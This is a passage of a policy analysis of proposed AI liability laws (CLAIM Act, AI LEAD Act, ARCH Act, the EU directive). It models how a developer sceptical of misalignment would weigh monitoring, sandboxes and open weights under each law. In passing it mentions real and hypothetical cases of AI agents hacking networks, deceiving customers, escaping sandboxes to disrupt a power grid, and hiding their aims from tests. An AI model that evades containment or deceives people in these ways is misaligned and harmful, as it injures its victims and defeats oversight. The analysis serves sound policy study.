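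Strict liability would probably slow some American developers, as these senators fear, but mainly those that take misalignment seriously. A developer with a *b* of 0.01 expects to pay so little that it has no reason to wait. A bill that relied on strict liability alone could therefore reduce the US lead without slowing the least cautious developers. This objection is weaker against a bill that requires a specific safeguard, because the safeguard costs a developer the same whether or not it believes in the risk.

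Democrats at the hearing preferred mandatory standards. Richard Blumenthal promoted a bill he had written with the Republican Josh Hawley, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems for risks such as loss of control. Other senators were negotiating a federal duty of care. Their draft would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

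A power to block a release could affect a sceptical developer more than any of the liability bills, since an official could use it before an accident. Its effect would depend on the official, though, and the present administration would rather leave safety to lawsuits. If Congress also overrode state liability laws and the commerce secretary never asked for proof, sceptical developers would face less pressure than they do now.

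### The proposals and where they stand

None of the American liability proposals has become law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. Targeted News Service calls it a discussion draft, which means she is seeking comments before introducing it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

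Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September, after a summer of intrusions by AI agents. Two days after Hawley first described his plans, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill.

Hawley also sponsors an older and broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), with the Democrat Dick Durbin. They introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Senator Peter Welch joined them in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. That month Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated a draft with a similar mix of negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. Her draft would also override state AI frameworks, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

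The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written two model bills for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability for very large harms. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would cover smaller harms by treating frontier models as products.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a written safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million of damage. LeCun opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses.

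The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims bring negligence claims under national law. It would also have committed the Commission to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance after five years. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which removed the most likely route to a European insurance requirement.

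### What a claimant would have to prove

Stanciuc reported that Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). If someone else's AI agent attacked a company's network, the company would not have to show which precaution the developer had failed to take. But the developer would still decide how much care to take based on its own estimate of the risk.

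That estimate is not always low. LeCun, for instance, accepts that agents break into computers and blames bad sandboxes. Suppose a developer who agrees with him expects its agents to cause 20 intrusions a year, each costing the victim $1.5 million, and expects a $12 million sandbox to prevent half of them. Under strict liability, the sandbox would save the developer $15 million a year in damages, so it would build one without changing its mind about misalignment. The CLAIM Act could therefore lead a sceptic to contain its agents better if the final text covers losses of this size.

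The Hawley-Murphy bill's standard is harder to determine. According to Roll Call, Hawley described liability for firms that recklessly design agents and for users who recklessly deploy them. Stanciuc describes liability for developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds like negligence. The difference matters for a sceptic because sincere disbelief can be a defence to recklessness but not to negligence.

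Disbelief would be a weak defence in this case, because every major developer now knows that agents can hack. The bill also applies existing criminal penalties for hacking to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Several senators argued that combining civil and criminal liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal penalties probably add little against misalignment. Ohm pointed out that legislators wrote such laws for human offenders and that the need to prove intent could limit them. A developer whose agent misbehaved by accident would not have had that intent.

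Under the AI LEAD Act, a claimant can win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The bill clearly covers misalignment, because its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer could not escape liability by arguing that nobody had designed its system to deceive people.

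The fourth route is strict liability, where the bill has the flaw that caught out Dean Ball. A claimant who alleges careless design must normally show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For strict liability claims, the bill doesn't define a defective condition, and its wording comes from a 1965 Restatement that courts have read in different ways. One judge might ask only whether the system was more dangerous than users expected, while another might also require an alternative design, which would make strict liability something like negligence.

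Courts could also infer a defect without proof of a specific fault if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This is close to the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan recommends. This inference would help after an agent's break-in if many similar ones had already happened, but it would help less after a new kind of misbehaviour, because nobody would yet know what ordinarily causes it.

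The Institute's product bill gives courts more guidance. A judge would have to consider whether people could monitor and stop the system in practice, whether the developer had reasonable safety protocols, and whether it had tested the system with enough rigour and independence. A developer can follow this list without accepting any of the reasons for it. Following the state of the art would not by itself be a defence, so a sceptical industry could not protect itself by agreeing to do little.

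The bill would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce the records, the court could draw the conclusion least favourable to it. Ramakrishnan worries that liability rewards developers who never look for danger, and this clause would make ignorance much less useful to them. By making carelessness easier to prove, it could cut the belief factor needed in the $20 million monitoring example by up to half, but a developer with a belief factor of 0.01 would still fall far short.

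Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. For misalignment, the directive's main weakness is its defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was on sale. A sceptical developer can't rely on its own ignorance, because the standard is what the most advanced knowledge would have revealed. But the defence does cover a system that hid its aims from every test known at the time.

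### Which developers, and how much harm

The ARCH Act applies once an AI model kills 100 people, seriously injures 500, does more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Harm to the 300 patients in the clinical trial example would not meet any of these thresholds unless at least 100 of them died. The patients would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability, which the Act preserves.

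This threshold excludes most of the accidents a sceptic expects. A developer who thinks catastrophe is science fiction may still believe that its agents will deceive a few customers or damage a few networks. Strict liability for those smaller harms would influence the developer, but strict liability for catastrophes covers only events it does not expect to happen.

There are two exceptions. First, deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over any 12 months, so a company with many users could reach 100 deaths through separate incidents. Second, disruption of infrastructure has no minimum cost. At the hearing, Hawley's examples of harm were an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. A developer who has read about the 2026 intrusions may find such an event easy to imagine.

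The Act covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. A catastrophe would prove that capability, but until one happens, a developer who thinks its model could never do such damage will conclude that the Act doesn't apply to it. Drafters could avoid this by defining covered models only by computing power and general ability.

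In other respects the Act is hard to escape. It reaches companies that control a developer's daily decisions about training and release, so a parent company could not avoid liability through a subsidiary it managed. It could also reach a founder personally, since it exempts individual directors only if they don't exercise that kind of control. For five years, publishers of open weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that a copy or a derived model causes. The Act would probably not cover accidents by rivals who hurried to catch up with an open model.

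The AI LEAD Act sets no minimum level of harm. It covers injury, property damage, emotional distress and financial or reputational loss, so it could compensate a company that spent heavily on investigating an intrusion but lost no data. But the clause creating the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general. The omission of companies may be an accident, since the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses and its definition of a claimant includes companies. Replacing "individual" with "person" would remove the doubt. The bill would also require foreign providers to register an agent in the US, which should help victims sue foreign developers such as France's Mistral.

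Only individuals can claim under the EU directive, which also excludes property used solely for business. Hugging Face therefore could not claim under it if another agent broke into its systems.

### Who pays when the developer cannot

The Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. The ARCH Act nevertheless relies on developers to pay. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them, which helps when a small company has adapted a richer company's model. If the developer worked alone, nobody else would owe anything under the Act.

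Under the AI LEAD Act, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business that deployed its system could owe whatever the developer would have owed. A hospital or a bank may be no better able to pay for a catastrophe, but it would have a reason to ask about safeguards before buying from a thinly funded developer. Its estimate of the risk may also be much higher than the founder's. The ARCH Act exempts these customers from liability under its own provisions. This protects businesses that can't inspect a model, but it also removes a reason they might have had to challenge a developer who dismisses the risk.

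EU governments may use compensation schemes to help victims when the liable company is insolvent, though the directive doesn't require them to create any. The directive itself sets no limit on damages.

The AI LEAD Act, the Institute's two bills and the EU directive do not require developers to carry insurance. This is their most serious omission when a developer is sceptical of the risk, because a premium is the only payment in a liability system that doesn't depend on the developer's own estimate of the risk. They also don't create a fund for uninsurable harm or charge a fee based on the risk of such harm.

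The ARCH Act might even make insurance harder to buy. To stop developers from pushing liability onto their customers, it voids any contract that obliges someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a developer for liability under the Act. A liability insurance policy is such a contract. A court would probably read the clause more narrowly in light of its purpose, but an insurer asked for $2 billion of cover may not want to rely on that. The Institute's product bill avoids the problem by limiting its ban to companies that develop, distribute or deploy the model. The ARCH Act could fix it by adding a sentence that exempts licensed insurers.

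None of these four texts provides for punitive damages after a near miss. The ARCH Act lets a state attorney general seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more if the harm involved critical infrastructure, but only a catastrophe triggers liability. The AI LEAD Act lets the US attorney general seek civil penalties for harms of any size. Neither act bases the penalty on the harm that could have occurred.

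| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What makes the developer liable | Smallest harm covered | Who else may pay | Whose estimate matters most before an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Harm by its agents, despite reasonable care | Unclear | Unclear | The developer's |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in September 2026 | Reckless design, or no reasonable limits on hacking | Hacking incidents | Users who deploy agents recklessly | The court's |
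| AI LEAD Act | Sent to committee in 2025 | Carelessness, poor warnings, a broken promise or a defect | Any | Deployers, if the developer is insolvent | The court's and the customers' |
| ARCH Act | Model bill for states | A catastrophe that its model causes | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or major infrastructure disruption | Other frontier developers that contributed | The developer's |
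| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill for states | A defect, judged partly by controls, protocols and tests | Any that state product law covers | Distributors and deployers that contributed | The court's |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9, 2026 | A defect | Injury, or damage to private property or data | National compensation schemes, if any | The court's |

The Senate Judiciary Committee explains that the AI LEAD Act's sponsors see it as an advantage that the bill relies on incentives and prescribes no particular steps. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a statement from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin said the bill would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". But incentives alone would do little to change the behaviour of a developer who expects no accident. Later statutes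 or regulations could add required steps, because courts would treat a system that broke an applicable safety rule as defective with respect to the risk that the rule addressed. Compliance would count in the developer's favour but wouldn't guarantee that it won. A rule requiring monitoring would therefore fit into the bill without any change to its text.

### A sceptical developer under the ARCH Act

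Suppose a state passes the ARCH Act. A developer with $50 billion sells its models there and has a *b* of 0.01 for misalignment. Like LeCun, it accepts that badly contained agents can hack, so its *b* for that risk is 1. It mostly accepts that criminals could misuse its models, so its *b* for misuse is 0.8. Until now, victims have had to prove negligence, and courts have found it half the time.

The Institute suggests that the Act take effect 90 days after enactment, which would give the developer time to reconsider four decisions. The table shows what each safer choice costs and how much the developer expects it to save in damages.

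| Safer choice | Cost to the developer | Expected saving before the Act | Expected saving under the Act | Does the Act change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misalignment | $20 million | $500,000 | $750,000 | No |
| A stronger sandbox | $6 million | $5 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Keeping a model's weights private | $30 million | About zero | $40 million | Yes |
| Cancelling a dangerous release | $300 million | Zero | $4 million | No |

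The same monitoring as before would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%. The Act raises the saving the developer expects from it by $250,000, which is far too little to make the monitoring worthwhile to the developer. The state's penalty adds little, because a 1.5-point drop in the chance of a $5 million penalty is worth $75,000 by the best estimate and $750 by the developer's.

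The sandbox is different because the developer believes in the danger it addresses. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent will escape from a test and shut down part of the power grid, doing $200 million of harm, and a $6 million sandbox would cut that chance to 1%. Under negligence, the developer expects to pay $5 million in damages without the sandbox and nothing with it, so skipping the sandbox saves $1 million. Under the Act, the developer must pay whenever the harm occurs, so the sandbox reduces its expected damages by $8 million and is worth building. Some of the protection might carry over to misalignment, although a sandbox built to prevent accidental escapes may not hold an agent that is trying to get out.

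Publishing the weights of a new model would be worth $30 million to the developer. On the best estimate, there is a 1% chance that someone will use a copy to do $5 billion of harm within five years, an expected loss of $50 million. The developer estimates the expected loss at $40 million, so it decides to sell access through its own servers instead, where it thinks it could block the misuse. Under current law it could publish with little fear of liability, because courts don't normally treat releasing a model as careless in itself. Keeping the model on its own servers also helps with misalignment, because the developer can then withdraw it.

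In the last decision, a system would earn $300 million, but its expected harm from misalignment is $400 million even with every reasonable precaution. The developer expects to pay $4 million and releases it. A competitor who accepted the best estimate of the harm would cancel the same product, and its customers might then buy from the sceptic.

More moderate sceptics would respond to the Act. It lowers the belief factor at which a developer buys the monitoring from 0.40 to 0.27, so a developer that thinks the risk is a third as large as the best estimate would now install it. But if the state's courts had already been finding carelessness every time, the Act would raise the threshold from 0.20 to 0.27.

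Lenders would also become more interested in monitoring a company that a $5 billion judgment would bankrupt. A bank with $500 million at stake would value the monitoring at $7.5 million, up from $5 million under the old rule.

The developer would change its first decision and buy the monitoring if the Act also required $2 billion of cover from an independent insurer that accepted the best estimate. Monitoring would lower its premium, so the developer would want it running before asking for a quote. But Trout expected insurers to sell only about $500 million of cover in 2025, which would be too little to change the decision. A legislature that added this requirement would therefore also have to create an insurance pool or fine developers who went without the monitoring.
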